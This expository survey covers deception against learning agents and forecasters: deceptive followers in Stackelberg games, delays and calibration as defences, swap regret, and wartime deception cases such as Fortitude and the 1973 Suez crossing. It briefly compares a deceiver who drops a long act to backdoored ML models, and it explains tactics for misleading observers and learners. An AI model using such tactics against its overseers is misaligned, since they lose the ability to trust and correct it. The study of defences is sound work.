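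Gan, Xu and colleagues also found that a leader who believed a deceitful follower usually lost little when there were few possible types. They suggest that in random games, the lies that help the leader offset those that hurt her. Her losses grew with the number of types.

Many of these policies rely on followers being nearly indifferent between their options, so the group also tested what happens when followers need a minimum advantage to act as the leader intends. With follower payoffs between −1 and 1, requiring an advantage of 0.001 did not reduce the leader's payoff, and requiring 0.01 reduced it by 2 or 3 percent. Requiring 0.1 lowered it by 33 to 39 percent in small games. The policies should therefore tolerate slight errors about what followers want, but not large ones.

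An old result about pricing is less encouraging. Suppose a patient buyer, whose private value for a good never changes, returns to the same seller many times. If the seller raises the price after each purchase, the buyer will refuse good offers to keep later prices low. The seller can't earn more by adjusting the price than by charging the best single price every time. Albert and colleagues call this the No Learning Theorem and argue that pricing is an exception. They proved that in random games, the probability that a leader can profit from learning about a fully strategic follower approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows.

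Their leader can commit to a policy and knows how likely each type of opponent is. They point out that learning generally does not help a leader who wants the best guarantee against any distribution of types. A learner who may be facing a liar therefore benefits a great deal from reliable outside knowledge of which opponents are likely, since it cannot get that knowledge from the liar's behavior.

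### Learning slowly

A deceiver makes sacrifices now to profit later, so a defender can weaken his motive by making him wait. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, assume that he values a payoff one round later at only γ times the same payoff now, where γ is less than 1. He may be impatient, or he may not expect to be around to collect. If the defender waits D rounds before acting on anything he does, a lie cannot bring him any benefit before then. With payoffs between 0 and 1 in each round, all the future benefits of a lie are worth at most

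γ^D / (1 − γ)

to him today, and he will not sacrifice more than that to tell it. To keep this amount below ε, she needs a delay of about

D = H log(H/ε), where H = 1/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the delay is 70 rounds. If γ is 0.99, it is 922.

Small lies remain possible. In the two-target example, the attacker loses 0.6 by attacking B instead of A when c is 0.6, but only 0.04 when c is 0.74. A delay can deter the first lie but leave the second worthwhile, so the defender's algorithm must tolerate wrong answers when the attacker is nearly indifferent between targets. Haghtalab and colleagues designed an algorithm that does this by leaving a margin for error whenever it draws a conclusion from an attack. The number of attacks it needs to observe grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, whereas for the best earlier method it grew with the cube of the number of targets.

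While the defender waits, she plays the best schedule found so far, so the delay loses her less as the search progresses. With n targets and T rounds, her total loss compared with knowing the best schedule from the start grows roughly in proportion to n(log T + H). If she doesn't know how patient the attacker is, she can run several searches with different delays and rely on the slower ones when the results conflict.

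These are theoretical guarantees, and they weaken as the opponent becomes more patient. As γ approaches 1, the necessary delay grows without limit.

### Hiding a goal from an observer

An agent may also want to keep an observer uncertain without teaching it any particular falsehood. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) asked how an agent can frustrate such methods. In their example, an adversary sends signals to a radar and studies the radar's responses. The adversary already knows what the radar is trying to maximize and wants to learn the radar's operating limits.

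The adversary's method comes from economics, where a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. Each response by the radar similarly produces a set of inequalities that its true limits must satisfy. If the radar always responds in the best way, its true limits satisfy them by a comfortable margin, and the adversary can be confident in its estimate. The radar can instead overstep its limits slightly, choosing the smallest violations that reduce this margin by a given amount. At the extreme, the true limits no longer satisfy the inequalities. The radar performs worse as a result, a sacrifice similar to the impostor's when it attacked B.

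*Deception in Optimal Control* (Ornik and Topcu, 2018) analyzes a deceiver with one goal. Robbers set out for one of several banks while the police watch every move and try to work out which one. The robbers gain if the police are wrong when the robbers arrive and lose if the police are right. A direct route would give the target away, so the robbers head toward another bank and turn late, when the police have little time to change their minds. Ornik and Topcu find the best route by treating the police's belief as part of the situation, along with the robbers' position. The robbers therefore need some idea of what the police believe, how they revise that belief and how they will act on it. The police follow a fixed rule for learning, so the model does not cover how they should respond if they suspect a trick.

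### When the deceiver drops the act

The robbers abandon their false goal at the moment that matters. Models of imitative deception rule this out by assuming that the deceiver never drops his false type. Gan, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that he might gain by switching back, but they leave that possibility out because a switch would alert the defender. That is a good reason if many rounds remain, but if the next attack is the last, or matters more than all the others, the defender learns of the deception too late.

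The assumption does not affect the original lie in the two-target example, because when the guard spends half the time at each target, the impostor already attacks A, the target he truly prefers. But the defender's remedy depends on the assumption. Guarding B 49 percent of the time deters him only because he would have to attack B to keep up the imitation. If he attacks A instead, he gets 1.5.

An attacker who is free to switch can also lie in a different way. Suppose N ordinary rounds are followed by a final round in which everything is worth k times as much. For the first N rounds, he acts as if A were almost worthless, so the defender keeps the guard at B nearly all the time and stops nearly all his attacks. He then attacks A in the final round.

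| Attacker's behavior | His payoff in each ordinary round | His payoff in the final round | Defender's payoff in the final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.75 | 0.75k | −0.25k |
| Acts throughout as if A were worth 1 | 1.5 | 1.5k | −0.5k |
| Feigns indifference to A, then attacks it | about 0 | about 3k | about −k |

Switching beats consistent imitation when 3k > 1.5N + 1.5k, that is, when k > N. The final attack must be worth more than all the earlier rounds put together. This condition is hard to meet for a poacher or a smuggler, but not for an army that repeats a harmless exercise until its enemy stops treating it as a warning. Backdoor attacks on machine learning models are similar, since the model behaves normally until the planted pattern appears.

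The limit on the damage also disappears. A defender who played her maximin strategy without trying to learn would lose 0.5k in the final round, but she loses twice as much if she learns from a deceiver who later switches. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who has persuaded the leader to cooperate can defect and leave her with −3, although she could have guaranteed herself −2.

The defender can protect herself by using only part of what she learns, but she gives up part of the benefit. Suppose she starts from an even split and the evidence suggests that the attacker prefers A. Each percentage point of the guard's time that she moves from B to A reduces her expected loss by 0.01 if he attacks A and increases it by 0.01 if he attacks B. The move is worthwhile only if she thinks he is more likely to attack A than B in the round she is planning for. His past behavior is poor evidence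 about that round if he has been preparing for it.

Gan, Xu and colleagues left the follower who switches back as an open problem. They tentatively thought that a well-chosen policy could still guarantee the leader at least as much as the best single schedule for an average opponent. Slow learning also helps against an impatient deceiver, even when the stakes are high. If one later round can be worth 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the delay needed to deter a deceiver with γ = 0.9 rises only from 70 rounds to 139. No practical delay would deter a deceiver willing to wait indefinitely for one decisive attack, because his γ is close to 1.

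## Forecasting against an opponent who contradicts every forecast

The remedies in the previous section all require some knowledge of the deceiver, such as which types he might imitate, how patient he is or whether he will keep up the act. A forecaster who knows none of this can stop trying to model him and aim only for calibration, which means that her stated probabilities match how often events happen, whatever he does. Of all the days on which she gives an event a 30 percent chance, it should happen on about 30 percent.

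### Why every fixed method fails

Suppose the opponent sees each forecast, makes the event happen if its stated probability is 0.5 or less, and prevents it otherwise. The event then happens on every day that the forecaster says 0.3 and never on days that she says 0.7, so both forecasts are off by 0.7. Her best forecast is 0.5, which is still off by 0.5 because the event always happens when she says it.

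The opponent doesn't even need to see the forecast. If her method is deterministic, meaning that past events completely determine the next forecast, he can run the method himself. Philip Dawid and David Oakes used this argument in 1985 to show that no deterministic method is calibrated for every possible sequence of events. (The 1954 theorem on public forecasts doesn't help, because it needs a continuous response and this opponent's response jumps at 0.5.)

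The forecaster in an earlier section who averaged past outcomes, and so said about one half every day, also fails, because calibration requires her to be right on average at each forecast value, not just overall. The event always happens on days when she says 0.499 and never on days when she says 0.501, so each group of forecasts is wrong by about half even though her overall average is right.

### Hiding the draw

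In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can be calibrated against any opponent if she chooses her forecasts partly at random. The opponent may know her method, everything that has happened so far, and the probability that she will choose each forecast. But he must decide whether the event happens without having seen which forecast she has drawn.

Suppose the forecaster uses only the ten values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. She has said 0.45 on 100 days, and the event happened on 60 of them, a surplus of 15. She has also said 0.55 on 100 days, and the event happened on only 40 of them, a shortfall of 15. Today she tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.45 and 0.55.

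| | Coin picks 0.45 | Coin picks 0.55 | Average change in surplus plus shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | Surplus grows by 0.55 | Shortfall falls by 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Event does not happen | Surplus falls by 0.45 | Shortfall grows by 0.55 | +0.05 |

An opponent who saw the coin would add 0.55 to her errors every day. Without seeing it, he adds 0.05 on average, whatever he does. This average is half the distance between the two forecasts, so she can reduce it by using a finer grid.

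Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe a method of Foster's that always finds a suitable forecast. If some value already has a good record, to within half a grid step, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise there must be two neighboring values like the pair above. The event can't happen too rarely on days when she says 0.05, because the tolerance reaches down to 0, and it can't happen too often on days when she says 0.95, because the tolerance reaches up to 1. So if no value has a good record, 0.05 has too many events and 0.95 has too few, and somewhere from 0.05 to 0.95 a value with too many must sit next to a value with too few. After T days, her expected calibration error exceeds the tolerance by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T. Gupta and Ramdas proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate in this game.

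The forecaster needs very little randomness. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, proved that for a yes-or-no event she needs to randomize between at most two forecasts, which can be as close together as she likes, though they must get closer over time if her calibration error is to vanish. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, considered an opponent who makes the event happen unless she is more likely than not to forecast above 0.5. If her possible forecasts always stay at least Δ apart, this opponent can force a calibration error of at least Δ/4, which is 0.025 for a gap of 0.1.

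Randomizing works only if the draw stays secret until the opponent has committed himself. Where that is impossible, Gupta and Ramdas suggest that the forecaster give an interval, such as "between 0.45 and 0.55". The judge then counts the upper end if the event happens and the lower end if it doesn't, which is more lenient than scoring a single number. Under this rule, only the two cells in the table above in which an error falls can occur, so the opponent can't make her record worse. With ten grid values, her error exceeds the tolerance by at most 10/T after T days, or 0.01 after 1,000 days, and she doesn't have to randomize.

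### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced another approach, called defensive forecasting, in 2005. The forecaster first decides how people will score her, then chooses each forecast so that her score cannot get much worse, whatever happens next. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) starts with a very lenient score, the difference between her average forecast and the share of days on which the event happens.

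Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let p be the forecast, and let A be the running total of her errors, y − p. A new day changes the square of this total as follows:

(new A)² = A² + 2A(y − p) + (y − p)²

The last term is at most 1. The forecaster can keep the middle term from being positive without knowing y. If A is positive, she forecasts 1, which means y − p can't be positive. Otherwise she forecasts 0, which means y − p can't be negative. After T days, A² is therefore at most T, and her average error is at most 1/√T.

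If she starts with 0, this rule is the same as forecasting the previous day's outcome. Against the contradicting opponent, her forecasts alternate between 0 and 1, like those of the model retrained on the latest outcome. Every forecast is wrong, but her average forecast is 0.5 and the event happens half the time, so she gets a perfect score.

A stricter score would have caught this. Perdomo and Recht let the forecaster choose any list of tests. Each test is a number that depends on her forecast and on whatever else she knows that day, and she passes it if her errors, multiplied by that number, average out to roughly zero. The constant 1 gives the lenient score. Suppose she adds p itself as a second test, which picks up errors that depend on whether her forecast was high or low. She now keeps two running totals, A for y − p and B for p(y − p), and looks at the function

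S(p) = A + Bp

If S(1) is at least zero, she says 1. If S(1) is negative and S(0) is at most zero, she says 0. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it equals zero at some p in between, and she announces that p. With other tests S may be a curve, and she finds p by repeatedly halving the interval. In every case (y − p)S(p) is at most zero whatever the outcome y, which keeps A² + B² below 2T by the same argument as before.

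The table shows the first ten days against the contradicting opponent, with the values of A and B before each forecast. On day 1 the forecaster has no past errors to correct, so she forecasts 0 without using the rule.

| Day | A | B | Forecast | Does the event happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | No |
| 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Yes |
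| 6 | 1 | −2 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 7 | 1.50 | −1.75 | 0.86 | No |
| 8 | 0.64 | −2.48 | 0.26 | Yes |
| 9 | 1.38 | −2.29 | 0.60 | No |
| 10 | 0.78 | −2.66 | 0.29 | Yes |

The forecasts gradually approach 0.5. This follows from multiplying each error by p − 0.5. The error is positive when the forecast is below 0.5 and negative when it is above, so the products are never positive, and each is at least half as large as the forecast's distance from 0.5. The products sum to B − A/2, which the rule keeps within about 1.6√T of zero, so the average distance from 0.5 is at most about 3.2/√T, or 0.032 after 10,000 days.

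For calibration, the forecaster needs a test for every forecast value. Perdomo and Recht use a formula from Vovk in which S(p) sums all past errors, giving more weight to days when her forecast was close to p. The method is deterministic but doesn't contradict Dawid and Oakes, because its tests vary smoothly, with 0.499 and 0.501 counting as almost the same forecast. To pass the strict version of the tests, she can randomly round her forecast before announcing it. On a grid with steps of 0.05, a forecast of 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2, so the announced value still averages 0.89.

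### A good record with no information

A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads every time is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, because the tosses have no pattern to predict. She would be just as well calibrated if she said 0.5 every day about an event that happens on alternate days, even though that event is easy to predict. Checking her forecasts separately on odd and even days would reveal the error, and defensive forecasting using that test would learn the pattern. The choice of tests therefore contains all her assumptions about which patterns might exist.

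Perdomo and Recht describe a forecaster who has to name a limit each day so that the outcome stays below it on 90 percent of days. She can name an impossibly high limit on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth. Her record will be almost exactly right even if she never looks at any data.

Stronger guarantees compare the forecaster's error with a baseline. With suitable tests, her squared error will be nearly as low as that of the best linear formula, chosen in hindsight, for turning the available information into forecasts. But an adversary will try to make sure that no such formula predicts well, and if that works, the guarantee allows her forecasts to be poor too.

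The forecaster's best forecast against this opponent is 0.5. If she announces a probability p of 0.5 or less, he makes the event happen, and her squared error is (1 − p)². If p is higher, he prevents it, and her squared error is p². Either way, the error is at least 0.25. Yet he follows a fixed rule, so anyone who knows it and hears her say 0.3 can be certain that the event will happen. She could act on that knowledge herself, as long as he responds only to what she announces.

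### Events that respond to the forecast

Perdomo used these methods to answer Morgenstern's old question about public forecasts. A method that passes its tests against every opponent also passes them against a population that reacts to forecasts, since the population can't do anything an opponent couldn't. The forecaster runs such a method for n rounds and then, as in Farina and Perdomo's mixtures, picks at random among the rules it produced. Perdomo proved that the resulting forecasts match outcomes on all the chosen tests, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The result holds for any reaction, including one with sudden jumps, as long as it depends only on the case and the forecast.

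His warning comes from a small example. Suppose that when the forecast is p, the event happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is correct. A forecaster who picks at random, with equal probability, between 0.5 and a value just above it will pass every test that varies smoothly with the forecast, but her squared error will be about 0.25, which is about the largest any forecast can produce here. If she always said 0, the event would happen 1 percent of the time and her error would be 0.01. Always saying 1 would give the same error.

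Perdomo also proved that a forecaster who passes the right tests is performatively stable, though not necessarily optimal. In his example, people mostly do what the forecast says, so the forecaster could have made them predictable by moving her forecast to an extreme. She can't do this against an opponent who contradicts every forecast, but a record of calibrated forecasts near 0.5 looks the same in both cases.

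### Regret and swap regret

Calibration turns out to be more useful for making decisions. Suppose a learner and an opponent play the same game for T rounds, and let u(b, a) be her payoff when she plays b and he plays a. Her regret compares what she earned with what the best single action would have earned:

Regret = max over b of Σ [ u(b, aₜ) − u(bₜ, aₜ) ]

Swap regret allows more detailed second thoughts. Let π be a replacement rule, such as "whenever I played Left, I should have played Right". Then

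Swap regret = max over π of Σ [ u(π(bₜ), aₜ) − u(bₜ, aₜ) ]

A learner is called no-regret, or no-swap-regret, if the corresponding sum divided by T shrinks toward zero against every opponent. Here too she has to randomize, because, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains, an opponent who can compute her next action can make it worth 0 and every other action worth 1. She then earns nothing, while at least one fixed action would have earned half the maximum.

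Many standard no-regret methods mostly play whichever action would have earned the most so far. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) presents a game in which an opponent can exploit this. In the version below, each cell lists the opponent's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
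| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value, the most he can get by committing to a mixed strategy that she knows, is 0. He would like her to play Right while he plays Bottom. But if he plays Bottom more than half the time, her best response is Mid, which gives him −2. If he plays it half the time or less, he gets at most 0 however she responds.

Now suppose he plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500, ignoring the small amount of randomness in her choices. After the first half, Left would have earned her 50 in total, Right 0 and Mid −500, so she has been playing Left. When he switches to Bottom, the total for Left falls by 1 per round and reaches 0 after 50 rounds. She then moves to Right. Mid is now the best reply by far, but its total is still −450 and doesn't catch up with Right's until the very end. She plays Right for 450 rounds, and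 he earns 2 in each of them. His average over the whole game is 0.9 per round instead of 0.

She has no regret, because she earned 0 in total and playing any single action in every round would not have earned more. But he played Bottom in all 450 rounds when she played Right, and Mid would have earned her 1 in each of them, so her swap regret is 450.

### Why low swap regret protects the learner

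In the rounds where a learner with no swap regret played some action b, the frequencies of the opponent's actions form a mixed strategy. Action b must be close to a best response to that strategy, since otherwise the learner would have gained by switching from b to another action in all those rounds. So the opponent earned about what he would have earned by committing to the mixed strategy and having her respond with b. By definition, this can't be more than his Stackelberg value. The same is true for each of her other actions, so over the whole game he can't average much more than his Stackelberg value.

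Learners can achieve this with a method from Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour. It runs a separate no-regret learner for each action, and each of these is evaluated on the rounds in which the main learner played that action. In the game above, the record for Right would start when she first played it and would contain only rounds in which he played Bottom, so Mid would look better almost at once.

Calibrated forecasts give the same protection. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) notes that a learner who always plays the best response to a calibrated forecast of the opponent's next action has low swap regret. Across the days when she made a particular forecast, it matched how often he took each action, so her best response to the forecast was also the best response to his play on those days. Her forecasts may be of little use for predicting his next move, but he can't exploit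 her trust in them to earn more than his Stackelberg value.

Deng and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the opponent can still get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by playing the right mixed strategy in every round. They also found that ordinary no-regret learning is enough to keep him from earning more than that value if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions.

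The defender in the previous section tried to learn the attacker's payoffs and then committed to a schedule as the leader. A no-swap-regret learner is instead a follower. She uses only her own payoffs and the attacker's past actions. Because she doesn't estimate his payoffs, he can't mislead her about them.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues proved the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022). If a learner has a swap regret of R on some sequence of T rounds, an opponent in some game can earn at least R/2 more in total than his Stackelberg value would give him over those rounds. Therefore, no property weaker than low swap regret can protect the learner in every game.

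### Where the protection is weak

The guarantee concerns long-run averages, so an opponent can gain for a long time before it takes effect. In an example from *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms*, the opponent always plays Up. If the learner plays Left, the opponent gets 1 and she gets 0. If she plays Right, he gets 0 and she gets, say, 0.01. His Stackelberg value is 0, because she should always play Right. But she loses only 0.01 each time she plays Left. With an average swap regret of 0.005, she could therefore play Left half the time and give him 0.5 per round. Reducing this to 0.05 requires a tenth of that regret, which takes about 100 times as many rounds because the standard bounds on average regret shrink with the square root of the number of rounds.

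A learner who is hard to manipulate may also be easier for an opponent to learn about. An opponent who doesn't know her payoffs has to find his best commitment by experiment. According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026), if she has no swap regret, he can get close to that commitment in a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the game. Against some learners who follow the action with the best total payoff so far, he needs exponentially many rounds in certain games.

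A bidder with a limited budget for a series of auctions must decide whether to spend now or save, and no method can guarantee her low regret, let alone low swap regret, against every sequence of opponents' bids. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* shows that she can still avoid manipulation and do well against an opponent whose strategy doesn't change.

Even if several learners each have no swap regret, an opponent can still manipulate them as a group. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) gives an example in which two learners each try to match an opponent's choice of 0 or 1, and the opponent gains when the learners disagree. If the opponent always chose the same number, both learners would learn it and agree. By alternating, the opponent keeps each learner choosing 0 and 1 with nearly equal probability, and because the learners draw independently,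 they disagree about half the time.

The theory also needs a stronger condition when the learner has private information, such as a bidder who sees each day how much an item is worth to her. Mansour and colleagues showed that if she runs a separate no-swap-regret method for each possible value, an opponent can still earn more than his Stackelberg value in some games, because what she does at one value affects how well he can exploit her at another. Their solution applies swaps to whole plans, each of which assigns an action to every value. With three actions and ten possible values there are 59,049 plans, and both the running time and the regret bound of their method grow with that number.

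## How wartime deceivers shaped the enemy's estimate

The guarantees in the previous section hold on average over many forecasts. A wartime intelligence staff may make only one forecast that decides a campaign, such as where an invasion will land, and being right on the others won't make up for getting that one wrong.

A wartime intelligence staff predicts where, when and in what strength the enemy will act by combining agents' reports, intercepted radio messages, aerial photographs and diplomats' remarks. The enemy knows roughly what evidence the staff uses and can produce much of it himself.

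*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig et al., 1980) distinguishes three aims of a deceiver: to change what the target believes, then to change what the target does, and finally to benefit from it. A plan can achieve the first aim and still fail. In East Africa in the winter of 1940–41, the British general Archibald Wavell wanted the Italians to expect an attack from the south, so that they would move troops away from the north, where he meant to attack. The Italians believed the story, but they responded by giving up the south and strengthening the north. The US Army's field manual on battlefield deception, *FM 90-2*, lists this case among deceptions with unwanted side effects. Wavell's deception chief, Dudley Clarke, concluded that planners should start from what they want the enemy to do, not what they want him to think.

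### A fictitious army in southeast England

In 1944 the Allies needed German troops to stay away from Normandy before the landings and for several weeks afterwards. Operation Fortitude was the part of their deception plan that covered northwestern Europe. It feigned threats to Norway and to the Pas de Calais, the stretch of French coast nearest to England, where Hitler and most of his generals already expected the invasion. Once the landings began, the Allies would pretend that Normandy was a preliminary attack, meant to draw off German reserves before a larger one at Calais.

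To make a second attack believable, the Allies led the Germans to think that the First United States Army Group was waiting in southeast England under General George Patton. Some of its divisions were real and would later go to Normandy, and others did not exist. Radio operators exchanged the messages a force of that size would send, dummy landing craft lay in the harbors, and Allied aircraft bombed the Calais area.

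Double agents supplied the details. By then the British security service, MI5, controlled practically all the agents that Germany thought it had in Britain. The Germans particularly trusted Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He told his German controllers in Madrid that he ran a network of more than two dozen informants, but he and his MI5 case officer had invented them. Roman Czerniawski, a Polish officer known as Brutus, claimed to be posted to Patton's army group and reported on its units.

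These agents mostly sent small details, such as the badge on a truck or the town where a division had its camp. German analysts matched the badges with radio traffic and put a division on their map. Once they had mapped enough divisions, they inferred that there was an army group in Kent and that it would land across the narrowest part of the Channel. According to the US Army, successful deceptions often require this kind of effort from the target, because people are less suspicious of what they have had to find or infer. By late May, the Germans believed the Allies had many more divisions in Britain than were there.

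MI5 also let Garbo send true information to protect his reputation. On the night of the landings, he tried to warn Madrid that the invasion fleet had sailed, when it was too late for the warning to help. The German radio station did not answer until morning, and he complained bitterly about its negligence. Three days later he used his reputation to support a report that Patton's army group had not moved, that Normandy was a diversion, and that the main attack would probably come at Calais. The message reached Hitler's headquarters, and the German command halted an SS armored division it had ordered toward Normandy. Other reports supported the same conclusion, so nobody can say how much Garbo influenced the decision. In July the Germans awarded him the Iron Cross.

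In *Stratagem*, a study of surprise and deception in war, Whaley (1969) counts 19 German divisions that stayed near Calais until 66 days after the Normandy landings. Daniel and colleagues put the wait at six weeks. Only three understrength German divisions were in Normandy to meet the eight Allied divisions that landed on the first day. As part of the deception, a lieutenant from the Army Pay Corps impersonated Field Marshal Montgomery. Whaley estimates that all the deceptions for the invasion occupied perhaps 2,000 servicemen, none of them regular front-line troops.

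### Reading the enemy's estimate

The Allies got more feedback than a spammer, who learns only whether a message got through. British codebreakers had broken German ciphers, including those used between Madrid and Berlin, so the Allies could read much of what their targets wrote to each other. They saw which reports the Germans trusted and which they doubted, and could adjust later reports. In late May, Hitler told Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, that he expected diversionary landings in several places, followed by the main attack across the Strait of Dover. Oshima cabled this to Tokyo, and American codebreakers read the cable before the invasion.

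Bacon's *Second World War Deception* attributes the Allies' success in six operations to seven factors, including this feedback, control of every key channel of information, central direction, secrecy and enough time. A deceiver without such advantages can look absurd. In 1941 Germany tried to hide its preparations against the Soviet Union by pretending that it would invade England. One part of this plan, Operation Shark, threatened to land eight infantry divisions on the English south coast. The US Army classes it as a failure and notes that only five landing barges and ten fishing boats were available to carry the force.

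Even excellent feedback can mislead. Fortitude's northern half was meant to keep German troops in Norway, and the Allies took it as proof of success when intercepted messages showed that no large force left. But according to the US Army, Hitler kept the troops there because he thought of Norway as his "zone of destiny", not because he believed the British story. The troops would have stayed whether or not the Germans expected an attack on Norway, so their staying was no evidence that the deception had worked. The Allies needed to look for something the Germans would do only if they believed the story, such as sending reinforcements.

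### Exercises on the Suez Canal

In 1973, Egypt needed Israel to make a different kind of mistake. Israel held the east bank of the Suez Canal with a small force and relied on reservists, who needed about two days to reach the front. If Israel concluded too late that war was coming, Egyptian troops could cross the canal before the reservists arrived.

Israeli military intelligence had a fixed theory, known as the Concept, that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory rested on good evidence, including documents from a highly placed Egyptian source, and for a time it was correct. In late 1972, however, President Anwar Sadat abandoned the policy it described and decided on a limited war that did not require such weapons. His troops would cross the Suez Canal and stay under the protection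 of their own anti-aircraft missiles.

Egypt also practiced conditioning, which means repeating a harmless pattern until the observer stops treating it as a warning. It called up reservists and released them some twenty times in 1973, and repeatedly held exercises near the canal. In the spring, one build-up looked so threatening that Israel's chief of staff ordered an expensive partial mobilization, although the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. No war came. Zeira's reputation rose, and the next mobilization became harder to justify. (Historians disagree about whether Egypt had seriously considered attacking that spring.)

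Egypt began another exercise at the start of October. It announced that officers could take leave for a pilgrimage to Mecca, sent some reservists home, and had soldiers fish and swim along the canal. Israeli observers also saw Egypt move bridging equipment forward. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer at Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise could be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on. Then the Soviet Union suddenly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. Early on October 6, Israel's Egyptian source warned that war would start at sunset. Egypt and Syria attacked at 2 p.m., before most Israeli reservists had arrived.

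American analysts were also taken by surprise. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, cites an internal review which found that they had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and had not considered the accumulated evidence as a whole. A force that grows by 3 percent a day looks much the same from one day to the next, but it more than doubles in a month.

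A simple calculation shows why repeated false alarms are so effective. Suppose an analyst begins with no opinion about how often exercises turn into attacks. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from repeated trials, then puts the chance that the next exercise is an attack at

1/(n + 2)

after n harmless ones. After twenty, it is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. If being caught unprepared is fifteen times as bad as mobilizing for nothing, mobilization is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack exceeds 1/15. The analyst should therefore stop recommending it after 13 false alarms.

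This would be sound if exercises turned into attacks at some fixed, unknown rate, but the Egyptians decided when that would happen. Suppose the attacker gains G if he catches the defender unprepared, loses F if she is prepared, and gets nothing if he doesn't attack. To deter him, she must mobilize with probability of at least

G/(G + F)

The number of past exercises does not appear in this formula. If G and F are equal, she has to mobilize for half of all exercises, however many have been harmless. Few countries could afford that, and an attacker whose exercises cost less than his enemy's mobilizations has a lasting advantage.

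The British conditioned German air defenses by repeatedly sending small groups of fast Mosquito bombers to Berlin along the same route. On the night of August 17, 1943, eight Mosquitoes flew there again, and 203 German fighters went to meet them. Meanwhile, 597 bombers attacked the rocket research center at Peenemünde and lost 40 of their number. According to a German account cited by the US Army, the fighters might otherwise have shot down another 160.

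### Existing beliefs and controlled channels

*Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a 1980 study sponsored by the CIA, compared deception planners' rules of thumb with psychology, game theory and historical cases. The US Army later adopted the study's ten maxims as doctrine. The best known is Magruder's principle, that it is easier to maintain an enemy's existing belief than to change it.

If a staff thinks Calais is four times as likely as Normandy, a deceiver would need evidence 16 times as probable under a Normandy plan as under a Calais plan to reverse those odds. To maintain the staff's original estimate, the deceiver only has to offset whatever true evidence leaks out.

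Real analysts resist change more than this calculation implies. Heuer cites experiments in which people who had first seen a blurred image found it harder to recognize the object even after the picture became clearer. Intelligence analysts likewise form an opinion while the evidence is poor and then fit later reports to it. Once they have put the opinion in writing, their organization also has an interest in defending it. Heuer's extreme example comes from John Masterman, who helped run the British double agents. The British once tried to discredit one of these agents so that the Germans would trust the others more, but whatever the agent did, the Germans would not believe that he had changed sides.

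In the historical cases, 110 of 131 deceptions matched what the enemy already believed. Hindsight may have inflated this number, since a historian who knows that a deception worked will easily find an earlier belief that it fitted. *Tactical Military Deception* (Van Vleet, 1985) discusses two manuals by Second World War practitioners, one from Eisenhower's headquarters and one by the German general Hans von Greiffenberg. The manuals agreed about secrecy, coordination and plausibility, but neither advised planners to exploit what the enemy already believed. Van Vleet thinks planners may have done so without naming it.

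Each channel of information that the deceiver doesn't control makes the target harder to deceive, while each additional one he does control makes the lie more believable, within limits. This is Jones's lemma, named after R. V. Jones, a physicist in British wartime intelligence. If each uncontrolled channel independently has a 20 percent chance of exposing the plan, the plan has an 80 percent chance of surviving one such channel but only an 11 percent chance of surviving ten.

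A deceiver can make an analyst overconfident by making one source look like many, as Garbo did with more than two dozen imaginary informants. Suppose she considers Calais and Normandy equally likely targets, and each report of an army opposite Calais is twice as probable if Calais is the real target. Five independent reports would multiply the odds by 32 and raise her confidence in Calais to 97 percent. But if one office in London wrote all five, and would have written them whatever the Allies planned, her confidence should stay at 50 percent.

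### Ambiguity and false certainty

Daniel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deception. One increases ambiguity by adding plausible alternatives until the enemy spreads his forces or waits too long. The other misleads the enemy by making him confident of one wrong answer.

The US Army illustrates ambiguity with a small model. An attacker strikes one site, and a defender can guard only one. If n sites look equally plausible, she guards the right one with probability 1/n, so he finds his target unguarded with probability

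1 − 1/n

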